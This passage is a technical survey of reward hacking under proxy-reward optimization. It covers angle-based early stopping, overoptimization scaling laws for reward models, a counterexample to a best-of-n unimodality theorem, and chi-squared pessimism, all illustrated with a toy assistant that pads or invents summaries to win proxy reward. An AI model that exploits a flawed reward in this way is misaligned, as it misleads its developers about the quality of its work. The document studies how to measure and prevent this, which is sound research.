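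The designer does not need a precise angle here, because any bound between about 5 and 90 degrees stops the path at the same place. But the rule does not account for which side of the proxy the true reward is on. The rewards 0.09, 0.10 and 1.01, which matched the true reward's correlation with the proxy under the uniform policy, are also 54 degrees from the proxy. If these were the true rewards, stopping at the edge would give a return of 0.58, while training to the end would give 1.01.

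Karwowski and colleagues add that the stopping point has the best worst-case return of any policy on the path, but this claim is slightly too strong. Suppose an agent faces three unrelated yes-or-no decisions equally often and starts by flipping a coin for each. The proxy favours "yes" in all three, by margins in the ratio 1 : 0.8 : 0.4. With an angle bound of 18 degrees, the rule stops before the third and last segment of the path, but finishing that segment would raise the worst-case gain by about 1.5%. The last segment lowers the return of some reward within the angle, but that reward had already gained more than the reward with the smallest gain. The more important guarantee still holds, that no step up to the stopping point lowers the return of any reward within the angle.

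The paper also gives an objective for maximizing the worst case over the whole polytope instead of along one path. In the three-action problem, this objective gives the same 47–53 mixture of careful and padded summaries as the stopping rule. That mixture is also the max-min policy of Liu and colleagues.

Another result is that, if both rewards have length 1, the regret from stopping early is at most the diameter of the polytope minus $\cos\theta$ times the distance travelled. With this scaling, the bound for the three-action problem is 1.18, which rules out very little, since the actual regret is 0.56 and the worst policy's regret is 1.34.

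### What happened in 30,400 runs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the account in four kinds of small environment: gridworlds of up to 14 by 14 squares, gridworlds with a cliff to avoid, random MDPs with up to 512 states, and tree-shaped MDPs. In each they drew two random rewards and set a random share of the entries to zero. One became the true reward, and ten mixtures of the two served as proxies, ranging from close to distant. They optimized each proxy at 27 strengths with one of two methods. *Maximal causal entropy* adds $\alpha$ times the policy's entropy, a measure of its randomness, to the reward. *Boltzmann rationality* chooses each action with probability proportional to $e^{Q^\star/\alpha}$, where $Q^\star$ is the best return available after that action. Here $\alpha$ is the strength of regularization, not an angle, and a smaller $\alpha$ means stronger optimization.

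These methods follow a curve instead of straight segments, and in the three-action problem they follow the same curve. The assistant's true return rises from 0.40 to a peak of 0.53 at $\alpha\approx0.37$, then falls to 0.42 at $\alpha=0.1$ and approaches 0.20 as $\alpha$ goes to zero. The peak is lower than on the steepest-ascent path because the assistant still sometimes refuses when it starts to favour padding.

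To measure the fall, Karwowski and colleagues rescale true returns so that the worst policy has 0 and the best has 1. The *normalized drop height* is the highest true return along the path minus the true return at the end. It is 0.38 for steepest ascent in the three-action problem and 0.33 for the curved path. It was above zero in 19.3% of the 30,400 experimental runs, each of which paired one proxy with one method.

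The stopping rule prevented every drop in true reward, excluding 320 runs in which the implementation failed numerically and gave no result. But stopping early also gave up a lot of potential true reward. The table shows the share lost under maximal causal entropy.

| Environment | Average loss | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Random MDPs | 10% | 0.1% |
| Trees | 20% | 10% |
| Gridworlds, random rewards | 29% | 21% |
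| Gridworlds, rewarded path | 41% | 36% |
| Gridworlds with a cliff | 44% | 44% |

Four out of five runs had no drop to prevent, so stopping early could hardly help in those. Even in the runs with a drop, the line Karwowski and colleagues fitted to the losses implies that stopping early helped, on average, only when the drop exceeded about 0.21. They reasonably conclude from these numbers that the method suits cases where avoiding a drop matters more than performance.

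The size of the drop depended mostly on the angle. Proxies at larger angles from the true reward gave larger drops (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks. Agents with lower discount factors had slightly smaller drops (a correlation of 0.07), and the number of states made no detectable difference.

### Random rewards and designed ones

The 19.3% frequency comes from one way of sampling rewards. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) notes that almost all pairs of random rewards are nearly orthogonal in high dimensions. Mixing a random reward into the true one therefore adds an error that points in no particular direction. But a designer's mistakes usually have a pattern, which can line up with a wall of the polytope.

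Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, analyse a proxy that rewards a useful intermediate step as if it were the goal. Their environment has three states. The agent waits in a common state, where each attempt to leave succeeds with a small probability. It then reaches an intermediate state with reward −1, from which it can move to a goal state with reward 20 and then back to the common state. If each attempt to leave has a 1% chance of success, the best policy reaches the goal about once every 102 steps and earns 0.19 per step on average. The proxy gives the intermediate state +1 instead of −1. Under the proxy, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while the policy that is best under the true reward earns 0.21. Under the true reward, staying there earns −1 per step, the lowest possible average.

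The angle between these two rewards is only 5 degrees because the goal's reward of 20 dominates both vectors. But no policy can spend more than 1% of its time at the goal, so the achievable region is a very flat triangle, and a slight tilt of the reward moves the optimum from one corner to another. Marklund and colleagues prove more generally that, if the goal is valuable and rare enough, the proxy's best policy is the worst possible one, however slightly the proxy mixes a state's reward with its long-term value.

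So a small angle does not guarantee that full optimization is safe, but the stopping rule handles this case if the designer knows the angle. Starting from a policy that picks actions at random, steepest ascent on the proxy first climbs to the policy with the highest true reward, then turns towards the one with the lowest. With a bound of 5 degrees, the rule stops at that turn.

### Knowing the angle

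The guarantee depends on the designer supplying a correct bound on the angle between the proxy and the true reward. If the angle is larger than the designer believes, the rule may allow as much damage as having no rule. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the bound from the amount of data behind a learned reward, or from an expensive source of true reward such as expert judgement. To use that source sparingly, they sketch a procedure in which training runs until the rule halts it, and the designer then obtains a proxy with a smaller angle. They prove that this reaches the optimal policy for the true reward after finitely many such improvements, provided that the angle can be made as small as necessary.

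When Karwowski and colleagues announced the paper on the forum LessWrong, John Wentworth objected that Goodhart's law is "about generalization, not approximation". He argued that optimizing a proxy gives a nearly optimal result if the proxy is close to the true reward everywhere, and that failures come from proxies that are right in familiar situations and completely wrong elsewhere. A co-author largely agreed, noting that the angle weights all states and actions equally, whether or not anyone ever visits them. Two rewards that agree on ordinary behaviour can therefore be a large angle apart.

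This answers the objection as far as the theorem goes, but it makes the bound harder to get. Designers have evidence from ordinary behaviour, from which they can infer little about the angle. If they choose a cautious bound, the rule may stop training almost at once. Another commenter described a Mario-playing agent rewarded for moving right. Moving right at first also makes the agent more likely to fall into a pit, so unless the bound excludes a true reward for falling into pits, training has to stop before the agent learns to jump the first one.

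### Larger systems and real training

Applying the rule also requires visit counts. In a small environment, the designer can get them by solving a system of linear equations, but in a large one the designer has to estimate them by running the policy many times, which is slow and gives noisy results. Computing the projection $M$ also requires inverting a matrix with a row for every state. Karwowski and colleagues designed a method that needs less computation, which trains shaping functions to find the projected reward, but they did not implement it.

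Training may also take a different route through the polytope. Experiments in *The Value Function Polytope in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) found that plain policy gradient, which adjusts a policy's parameters to raise its return, moves from corner to corner instead of taking the shortest path. Methods that limit how far each update can move the policy follow smoother paths. According to *Central Path Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), with small steps these methods follow a curve on which each policy is optimal under a steadily weakening penalty for leaving the start, similar to the entropy curve in the three-action problem. Theorem 1 compares any two policies, so stopping before the first step that fails its test still avoids a drop on any of these routes. Stopping there may sacrifice some return, because an irregular path can fail the test early and pass it again later.

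A bad proxy can do harm without making the true return drop. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that policy gradient can stall near a bad output if the proxy scores that output above the starting policy's average but below the best output. Suppose the proxy gave padding 0.8 and a careful summary 0.9. Full optimization would then end at the careful summary, and steepest ascent from the centre would never lower the true return. But policy gradient starting from a policy that mostly pads could still spend a long time near padding, with a true return close to 0.2.

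## True reward as a function of optimization strength

In 2022, Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes as optimization gets stronger. Because human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of optimization, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold reward. It labelled pairs of answers to the same prompt, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. They trained proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a language model with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, and tracked the gold reward throughout.

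### Two formulas

The gold reward followed a simple curve when they plotted it against $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)}$, the square root of the divergence from the starting policy. With the starting policy's gold reward set to 0, the curves were

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d\,(a-b\ln d),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are positive numbers fitted separately for each method. The best-of-n curve peaks at $d=a/(2b)$ and is back at zero at twice that distance, or four times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning curve peaks at $d=e^{a/b-1}$ and is back at zero at $e$ times that distance, or 7.4 times the divergence. Gao and colleagues doubt the second formula near the start, where its slope is infinite. The alternatives they tried either extrapolated worse or needed another parameter.

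Gao et al. chose the best-of-$n$ formula after seeing data up to $n=1{,}000$, a KL divergence of about 6, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, a divergence of about 10. Neither this formula nor the one for reinforcement learning can hold at arbitrarily large divergences, because both eventually fall without limit, while the gold reward on any finite set of answers has a minimum.

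Larger proxies did better. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of $a$ fitted all proxy sizes and $b$ shrank as the proxy grew, so a larger proxy's curve peaked later and higher. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance, whatever their size. More data helped after that, but the coefficients followed no clean trend. A larger language model (6 billion parameters) started with a higher gold reward and gained less, but peaked at almost the same divergence.

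The reinforcement learning formula also gives an estimate of how much fresh data would help. Suppose the designer trains a new proxy after each of $k$ equal stretches of training, that $a$ and $b$ stay the same, and that the distances add up. The total gain is then $k$ times the gain over a distance $d/k$, which exceeds the gain from one long stretch by $b\,d\ln k$. Gao and colleagues did not test this estimate, and it cannot hold for very large $k$.

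KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Reinforcement learning needed far more of it than best-of-n for gold reward to peak and then fall, but the two methods looked much more alike when gold reward was plotted against proxy reward. The divergence for best-of-n was also calculated, using the expression $\ln n-(n-1)/n$. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that this expression is only an upper bound. In the three-action problem with a uniform reference policy, for example, the true divergence can never exceed ln 3, about 1.1, while the expression grows without limit as $n$ increases. The error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability of the most likely answer. At $n=60{,}000$, this guarantees accuracy only if no answer has a probability above roughly one in a hundred billion, which is plausible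 for long answers but not for very short ones.

The hump also appears without a separate reward model. Some methods train a language model directly on comparisons, using the policy itself as the reward model. Under a KL penalty of weight $\beta$, the optimal policy is an exponential reweighting of $\pi_0$, so the reward of an answer $y$ is $r(y)=\beta\ln\big(\pi(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$ plus a constant. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) tested three such methods on models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, trained to summarize Reddit posts. GPT-4 compared their summaries with those in the dataset. The win rate generally rose and then fell as the divergence grew, although the largest model showed little or no fall under one method. The runs with the loosest penalties often did best after a quarter of a single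 pass through the data. The reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well. The results therefore support a hump in $d$ but don't show which formula is right.

### How much data supports how much optimization

Neither formula says how the curve depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive a limit that includes both the data and the divergence. In their model there is a large pool of possible answers, whose gold rewards are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability $p$. The designer has $M$ comparisons, picked without knowing the rewards or the prompt. The starting policy knows nothing about the rewards either,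 so it earns $\mu$ on average. A policy that uses the comparisons and has a KL divergence of at most $K$ can then gain at most

$$\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}}.$$

The proof has two parts, one for each quantity in the minimum. The first uses a standard inequality: the average of any quantity under a new distribution is at most the KL divergence plus the logarithm of the average of its exponential under the old one. Applied to $t$ times the reward's excess over $\mu$, for any $t>0$, it gives

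$$t\,\Delta\le K+\frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing $t=\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$ gives $\Delta\le\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. This is a straight line in $d$, like the early part of the best-of-n curve.

The second part counts answers. $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ answers and give no information about the others, so choosing one of the others gains nothing on average. On average, at most $2pM$ of the compared answers are relevant to the prompt, and the best of that many normal draws exceeds the mean by at most about $\sigma\sqrt{2\ln(1+2pM)}$ on average.

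The bound is nearly tight. A designer can use the $M$ comparisons on every pair among $\sqrt{2M}$ answers, which reveals their full ranking. For large $K$ and $M$, the gain is then about $\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ln(p\sqrt{2M})\}}$, which is within a factor of about $\sqrt2$ of the bound. Noisy labels give the same result in the limit.

The most a policy can gain therefore rises very slowly with more data. With $p=1$, it is $4.2\sigma$ with 3,000 comparisons and $5.2\sigma$ with 300,000. Aouad and colleagues conclude that $K$ should grow like $\ln(pM)$, so ten times as much data justifies 2.3 more units of KL divergence, or about ten times as many samples in best-of-n. This rule gives the rate at which to increase $K$ but little guidance on where to set it. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the upper bound stops rising at $K\approx13.3$ (1.6 million samples in best-of-n), while the gain from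 the ranking construction stops rising at about 6.6 (2,100 samples). Choosing $K$ is also difficult because $p$ can't be observed.

Aouad and colleagues also say that raising $K$ faster than this risks overoptimization, but their theorem does not show this, because the bound levels off as $K$ grows and never falls. In their construction the proxy is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so average proxy reward equals average gold reward for every policy that uses the comparisons, and loosening the limit on $K$ can only help. Gold reward can fall only if the proxy estimates it less accurately from the same data, as trained reward models do.

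Their experiment follows the 2022 design with newer models. The gold reward came from a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. The data ranged from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, with 300 for each prompt. For every proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold reward that any $n$ achieved. For the smallest proxy, a line in $\sqrt{\ln M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 80.3% for $\sqrt M$ and 57.1% for $M$. The pattern held when a third of the preference labels were flipped, though the fits were somewhat looser.

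These results show convincingly that the peak grows extremely slowly with data. They give weaker support to the square root, because $\sqrt{\ln M}$ and $\ln M$ are almost linearly related over this range. The plain logarithm explained 99.0% for the smallest proxy, and with noisy labels it explained slightly more than the square root did. The square root's advantage was clearer for the larger proxies. The experiment also does not test the mechanism in the proof. Taken literally, the model predicts no gain on new prompts, whose answers never appeared in a comparison. Real reward models learn features that carry over from one answer to another, and the theory represents this only through the single number $p$.

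### The softmax curve for three actions

In the three-action problem, a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ with a uniform reference policy has the same effect as the earlier entropy bonus, so it produces the same complete curve of true reward against optimization strength. Each action gets a probability proportional to $e^{\text{proxy}/\beta}$ (softmax weighting), and a smaller $\beta$ means stronger optimization.

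| β | Careful | Padded | KL divergence | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.63 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.89 | 0.52 |
| 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 0.53 |
| 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.42 |
| Approaching 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.10 | 1 | 0.20 |

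For softmax weighting, the rate at which true return changes with $1/\beta$ equals the covariance between the true and proxy rewards under the current policy. Under the uniform policy the covariance is positive, because both rewards score refusals low. As refusals become rare, the covariance depends mostly on the careful and padded summaries, which the two rewards rank in opposite order. The covariance reaches zero at $\beta\approx0.37$, where true return peaks. So a positive correlation under the reference policy, which Laidlaw and colleagues require of a proxy, guarantees only that true return rises at the start of optimization.

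Best-of-n does worse than softmax weighting on this problem. Picking the better of two samples gives a true return of 0.44 at a KL divergence of 0.16, where softmax weighting gives 0.51. With three samples the true return falls back to 0.40, and with four it is 0.35. Best-of-n uses only the order of the proxy rewards, so it selects padding over a careful summary just as often as it would if their proxy rewards were far apart, while softmax weighting gives nearly equal weight to rewards of 0.9 and 1.

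### Whether the curve can turn twice

All the curves so far have a single peak. In *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025) state that, for a class of methods that includes best-of-n and any bounded true reward, the average true reward either moves in one direction as optimization strengthens or has exactly one turning point (Theorem 1). If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the *hacking threshold*. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, looks for this threshold by using a sample of answers with known true rewards to find where the curve's slope is zero.

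The theorem is false for best-of-n. To see why, rank the reference policy's answers by proxy reward and let $u$ be an answer's quantile, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest. All $n$ samples fall below $u$ with probability $u^n$, so the winner's quantile has density $nu^{n-1}$. If $Q(u)$ is the mean true reward at quantile $u$, the average true reward of best-of-n is

$$f(n)=\int_0^1 Q(u)\,n\,u^{n-1}\,du.$$

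Khalaf and colleagues treat $n$ as continuous and differentiate, which multiplies the integrand by $1/n+\ln u$. This factor is negative below $u=e^{-1/n}$ and positive above it, so for a fixed $n$ its product with a nonnegative $Q$ changes sign at most once. They then apply a theorem of Samuel Karlin. In *On Normal Variance-Mean Mixtures*, Yu (2011) states that if a function changes sign once, its average over a suitable family of distributions changes sign at most once as the family's parameter varies. But the theorem requires the same function for every parameter value, and here the function depends on $n$. The point where it changes sign moves from $u=0.37$ at $n=1$ to $0.97$ at $n=30$ and $0.999$ at $n=1{,}000$.

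A counterexample needs only four bands of answers. Suppose the true reward is 0 below the proxy quantile 0.3, 1 from there to 0.9, 0 from there to 0.999, and 5 above that. The winner of $n$ samples lands between quantiles $s$ and $t$ with probability $t^n-s^n$, so the average true reward is

$$f(n)=0.9^n-0.3^n+5\,(1-0.999^n).$$

| n | 1 | 2 | 10 | 30 | 100 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average true reward | 0.605 | 0.730 | 0.398 | 0.190 | 0.476 | 3.16 |

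The curve rises, falls by about three quarters, then rises far above its first peak. This true reward is bounded and nonnegative, as the theorem requires, and smoothing the jumps slightly would barely change the numbers.

Khalaf and colleagues also claim that the slopes of the true reward at the two ends of the proxy ranking determine the shape of the curve, and that the true reward improves steadily if both slopes are positive. Adding $0.01u$ to the true reward in the example makes both slopes positive, but the average true reward still falls from 0.74 at $n=2$ to 0.20 at $n=30$.

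The hacking threshold also doesn't exist in this example. Their definition requires the true reward to stay below its value at the threshold for all stronger optimization, and no $n$ satisfies that. Formally, then, there is no reward hacking, even though the true reward is much lower at 30 samples than at 2. The slope of the true reward is zero near $n=2$ and again near $n=29$, so a search for a point of zero slope could return the worst $n$ instead of the first peak.

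### When there is only one peak

A correct version of the theorem restricts the true reward. Drawing one more sample changes the average true reward by

$$f(n+1)-f(n)=\int_0^1 u^n(1-u)\,dQ(u),$$

where $dQ(u)$ is the change in mean true reward at quantile $u$. In the example, the three jumps give

$$0.7\times0.3^n-0.1\times0.9^n+0.005\times0.999^n.$$

The first term dominates at $n=1$, the negative second term from $n=2$ to 28, and the third from $n=29$ onward. Improvements low in the ranking matter at small $n$, while changes near the top matter only when $n$ is large.

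If $Q$ rises up to some quantile and falls after it, all the positive contributions come from below that quantile and all the negative ones from above it. Each extra sample multiplies the contribution at $u$ by $u$, so the negative contributions shrink more slowly than the positive ones. Once an extra sample stops helping, no later one helps. *Whether or Where?* (2026) proves this and uses it to justify stopping at the first $n$ where another sample does not help. In the three-action problem, the mean true reward goes from 0 to 1 to 0.2 as the proxy reward rises, so the expected true reward of best-of-$n$ has a single peak, at $n=2$.

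For other families of policies, even this restriction on the true reward may not be enough. Khalaf and colleagues assume *total positivity of order two*, which means that stronger optimization always shifts relative probability towards higher proxy rewards. *On Preserving or Reversing Higher-Order Unimodality and Convexity by Sign-Regular Kernels* (Derbazi, 2025) shows that a transformation of sequences must meet a condition of order three to guarantee that a single peak survives. Best-of-n meets this stronger condition.

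The condition on the true reward holds in one natural model of verifiable tasks. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) assumes that a reward model's scores are normally distributed for correct and for incorrect answers, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect ones vary more, the probability that an answer is correct first rises with its score and then falls. The accuracy of best-of-n does the same, and incorrect answers catch up at roughly $n^\star$ samples, where

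$$\ln n^\star=\frac12\Big(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\Big)^2.$$

If the means are 1 apart and the standard deviations differ by 0.5, $n^\star$ is about 7. If the standard deviations differ by 0.25, it is about 3,000. The formula gives only the order of magnitude of the peak, but the safe number of samples depends strongly on the spread of the wrong answers' scores. Heavy-tailed errors can also make true reward rise and then fall. In simulations by Kwa and colleagues with errors independent of true reward, true reward began to decline at an $n$ of about 100 to 1,000 in most heavy-tailed cases, while with normal errors it kept rising.

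Averaging over prompts can break the condition even when every prompt satisfies it. Suppose the true reward for half of the prompts is 1 between quantiles 0.3 and 0.9 and 0 elsewhere, and for the other half it is 5 above quantile 0.999 and 0 below. The first curve has one peak and the second only rises, but their average is half of the counterexample's curve. *Whether or Where?* describes a similar case, in which the true reward peaks early for easy prompts and late for hard ones, and recommends examining such groups separately.

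In the 2022 experiments, the gold reward for one question fell and then rose as the number of sampled answers grew. The question was what is full of holes but still holds water. Out of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy reward was "A sponge", with a gold reward of 0.48. The best of 100 was a tornado, with −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was a pothole, with 0.55. These are single draws, not averages, so they do not prove that the underlying curve turns twice. Gao and colleagues found a clear rise and then fall only after averaging over many questions.

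Khalaf and colleagues ran an experiment in which true reward equalled proxy reward except among the top-scoring answers, where it fell as proxy reward rose, creating a single peak. When this decline affected the top 5% of answers, choosing among the samples by softmax weighting at the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n, from around 50 samples onwards. In another experiment, they trained small proxies on a gold model's preferences and scored 12,600 answers to each of 800 prompts. They could locate a threshold whenever a peak appeared, but only by using gold rewards or searching over settings.

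A small sample with known true rewards can fail to show a later reversal in true reward. In the counterexample, a designer who obtains true rewards for 200 random answers has an 82% chance of seeing none from the top thousandth. True reward would then appear to peak at two samples and only decline after that.

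## Why an accurate reward model can still give a bad policy

People usually judge a reward model by its average error on data like its training data, most of which come from the reference policy. Optimization then moves the policy towards outputs that the reference policy rarely produces, which have little weight in that average. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, call it an *error-regret mismatch* when the reward model has a low error on the data distribution but the policy trained on it has a large regret.

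Suppose an assistant receives requests for summaries and can refuse, write a good summary or write one full of invented facts.

| Action | Reference policy | True reward | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Good summary | 49.9% | 1 | 1 |
| Invented summary | 0.1% | 0 | 2 |

The reward model is exactly right 99.9% of the time. Its mean absolute error is 0.001 × 2 = 0.002, its mean squared error (MSE) is 0.001 × 4 = 0.004, and its correlation with the true reward under the reference policy is 0.99. Yet the policy that maximizes the proxy return always invents. Its true return is 0, compared with 0.499 for the reference policy and 1 for the best policy.

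### The change-of-measure inequality

Let $e(a)$ be the proxy reward of action $a$ minus its true reward. The average error under a new policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_a\pi(a)\,e(a)=\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,\frac{\pi(a)}{\pi_0(a)}\,e(a)\le\sqrt{\sum_a\frac{\pi(a)^2}{\pi_0(a)}}\,\sqrt{\sum_a\pi_0(a)\,e(a)^2}.$$

The equality multiplies and divides by $\pi_0(a)$, and the inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz. The sum under the first root is $1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$ and the sum under the second is the MSE, so

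$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[e]\le\sqrt{\big(1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)\big)\cdot\text{MSE}}.$$

This is the *change-of-measure inequality*. Theorem 5.1 of Laidlaw and colleagues also relies on it. For the policy that always invents, $1+\chi^2$ is 1,000 and the bound is $\sqrt{1000\times0.004}=2$, which equals the actual error. So no bound that uses only the chi-squared divergence and the MSE can be tighter.

The factor $C^\pi=1+\chi^2(\pi\|\pi_0)$ measures *coverage*, or how well data from the reference policy represent what $\pi$ does. A small value means good coverage. The factor is 2 for the policy that always writes a good summary and 1,000 for the policy that always invents.

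If $\hat\pi$ maximizes the proxy return and $\pi^*$ is the best policy, the regret of $\hat\pi$ is at most

$$\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\cdot\text{MSE}}+\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\cdot\text{MSE}}.$$

In the example these terms are 0.09 and 2, so the danger comes entirely from the poor coverage of the policy that training finds. The coverage of $\pi^*$ matters for any method. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) prove a lower bound on regret for every method that uses only the reward model and samples from the reference policy. For any feasible $C \ge 16$, each such method has a regret of at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C\cdot\text{MSE}}$ on some problem where the coverage factor of the policy it is compared with is at most $C$.

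### Small errors everywhere, or limited ratios

If the reward model errs by at most $\varepsilon$ on every action, a policy that maximizes it has regret of at most $2\varepsilon$, whichever actions it takes. Fluri and colleagues prove that a sufficiently low expected test error also guarantees low regret, but that for any fixed test error, some realistic data distributions still allow high regret. In the example, overrating invented summaries by less than 1 would be harmless, but guaranteeing this requires an MSE below 0.001. If the reference policy wrote an invented summary only once in a million requests, the MSE would have to be below one in a million. A language model gives many possible texts a far lower probability than that.

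Another condition is that the new policy multiplies no action's probability by more than $n$, which gives $C^\pi\le n$. Best-of-n meets this condition, so its average error is at most $\sqrt{n\cdot\text{MSE}}$. In the example, the true return of best-of-n peaks at 0.99 with 9 samples and falls to 0.37 with 1,000.

Huang, Block and colleagues show that the error can actually grow this way. For every $n$ beyond a small constant, there is a problem on which best-of-n has a regret of roughly $\sqrt{n\cdot\text{MSE}}$. A larger $n$ makes good answers easier to find but also makes it more likely that best-of-n picks an overrated one. In the worst case, regret shrinks only like $\text{MSE}^{1/3}$ even with the best $n$, while the lower bound shrinks like $\text{MSE}^{1/2}$.

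### Pessimism

A designer can also subtract from the proxy return an allowance for how wrong it might be. This principle is called *pessimism*, and the change-of-measure inequality suggests an allowance based on coverage. Let $\hat\pi$ maximize the proxy return minus $\beta C^\pi$. For any other policy $\pi^*$, three steps bound the shortfall of $\hat\pi$:

1. The proxy return of $\pi^*$ is at least its true return minus $\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\cdot\text{MSE}}$.
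2. The penalized proxy return of $\hat\pi$ is at least that of $\pi^*$.
3. The proxy return of $\hat\pi$ exceeds its true return by at most $\sqrt{C^{\hat\pi}\cdot\text{MSE}}$. This is at most $\beta C^{\hat\pi}+\text{MSE}/(4\beta)$, because $\sqrt{xy}\le\beta x+y/(4\beta)$.

The penalty cancels the term $\beta C^{\hat\pi}$, which leaves

$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\le\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\cdot\text{MSE}}+\beta C^{\pi^*}+\frac{\text{MSE}}{4\beta}.$$

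The bound no longer depends on the coverage of $\hat\pi$. With the best $\beta$, its right-hand side is $2\sqrt{C^{\pi^*}\cdot\text{MSE}}$, or 0.18 in the example, where plain maximization has a regret of 1. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove a bound of this form for training on human comparisons. Choosing $\beta$ well requires knowing the MSE and $C^{\pi^*}$, which designers rarely do.

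### KL and chi-squared penalties

The usual KL penalty does not make the same allowance, because the policy that always invents has a KL divergence of only ln 1,000, about 6.9. The table gives the true return in the example under penalties of $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ and $\beta C^\pi$. The weights of the two penalties are on different scales, so the useful comparison is how wide a range of weights works for each.

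| β | KL penalty | Chi-squared penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| 0.2 | 0.77 | 0.996 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.95 |
| 0.0005 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The KL penalty gives a true return above 0.9 only for $\beta$ between 0.26 and 0.41, where the largest value is about 1.6 times the smallest. The chi-squared penalty does so from 0.005 to 0.31, where the largest is 62 times the smallest. Under a KL penalty, an action's probability grows exponentially with its score, so a high enough score can outweigh any rarity, whereas under a chi-squared penalty it grows only linearly. Huang, Zhan and colleagues show that, for rewards between 0 and $R$, a KL penalty can multiply an action's probability by about $e^{R/\beta}$, while their version of the chi-squared penalty limits the factor to about $1+R/\beta$. For $R=2$ and $\beta=0.1$, these factors are about 485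 million and 21.

They also give an example in which the error comes from missing data. Half the time, the reference policy takes a safe action worth ½, and most of the rest of the time it takes a worthless one. It takes each of two other actions with probability $1/(2n)$. One of these is worth 1 and the other 0, and with $n$ comparisons there is a fair chance that the data contain neither. If the reward model then swaps their values, a policy trained with a KL penalty with $\beta\le1/(2\ln n)$ loses at least about ¼ compared with always taking the safe action. A larger $\beta$ can reduce this loss. With $n=100$, the loss is 0.08 at the best KL weight and 0.01 at the best chi-squared weight. Huang, Zhan and colleagues need a more elaborate construction to show that every KL weight can fail.

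They trained a one-billion-parameter model to summarize Reddit posts and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline's. Their method uses a chi-squared penalty and changes one line of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons under an implicit KL penalty. With a standard penalty weight of 0.05 and one pass through the data, their method won 56.5% of comparisons and DPO won 55.8%, a difference within the noise. After four passes, the figures were 48% and 38%. With a tenth of the weight and four passes, they were 51.6% and 0.5%. At equal weights, the new method also kept the policy closer to the reference policy, so part of the gap comes from comparing a stronger penalty with a weaker one. The results show that the chi-squared penalty is easier to tune, but give little evidence that its best result is better.

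Huang, Block and colleagues get a similar result without training, by sampling many answers and accepting each with a probability that reproduces the chi-squared penalty. On grade-school math problems with a weak reward model, best-of-8,192 lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while their method raised it by 0.9%. With stronger reward models the two methods were often statistically indistinguishable, even though the researchers chose the best penalty weight for their own. They suspect this is because the tasks have answers that are either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n is already close to optimal.

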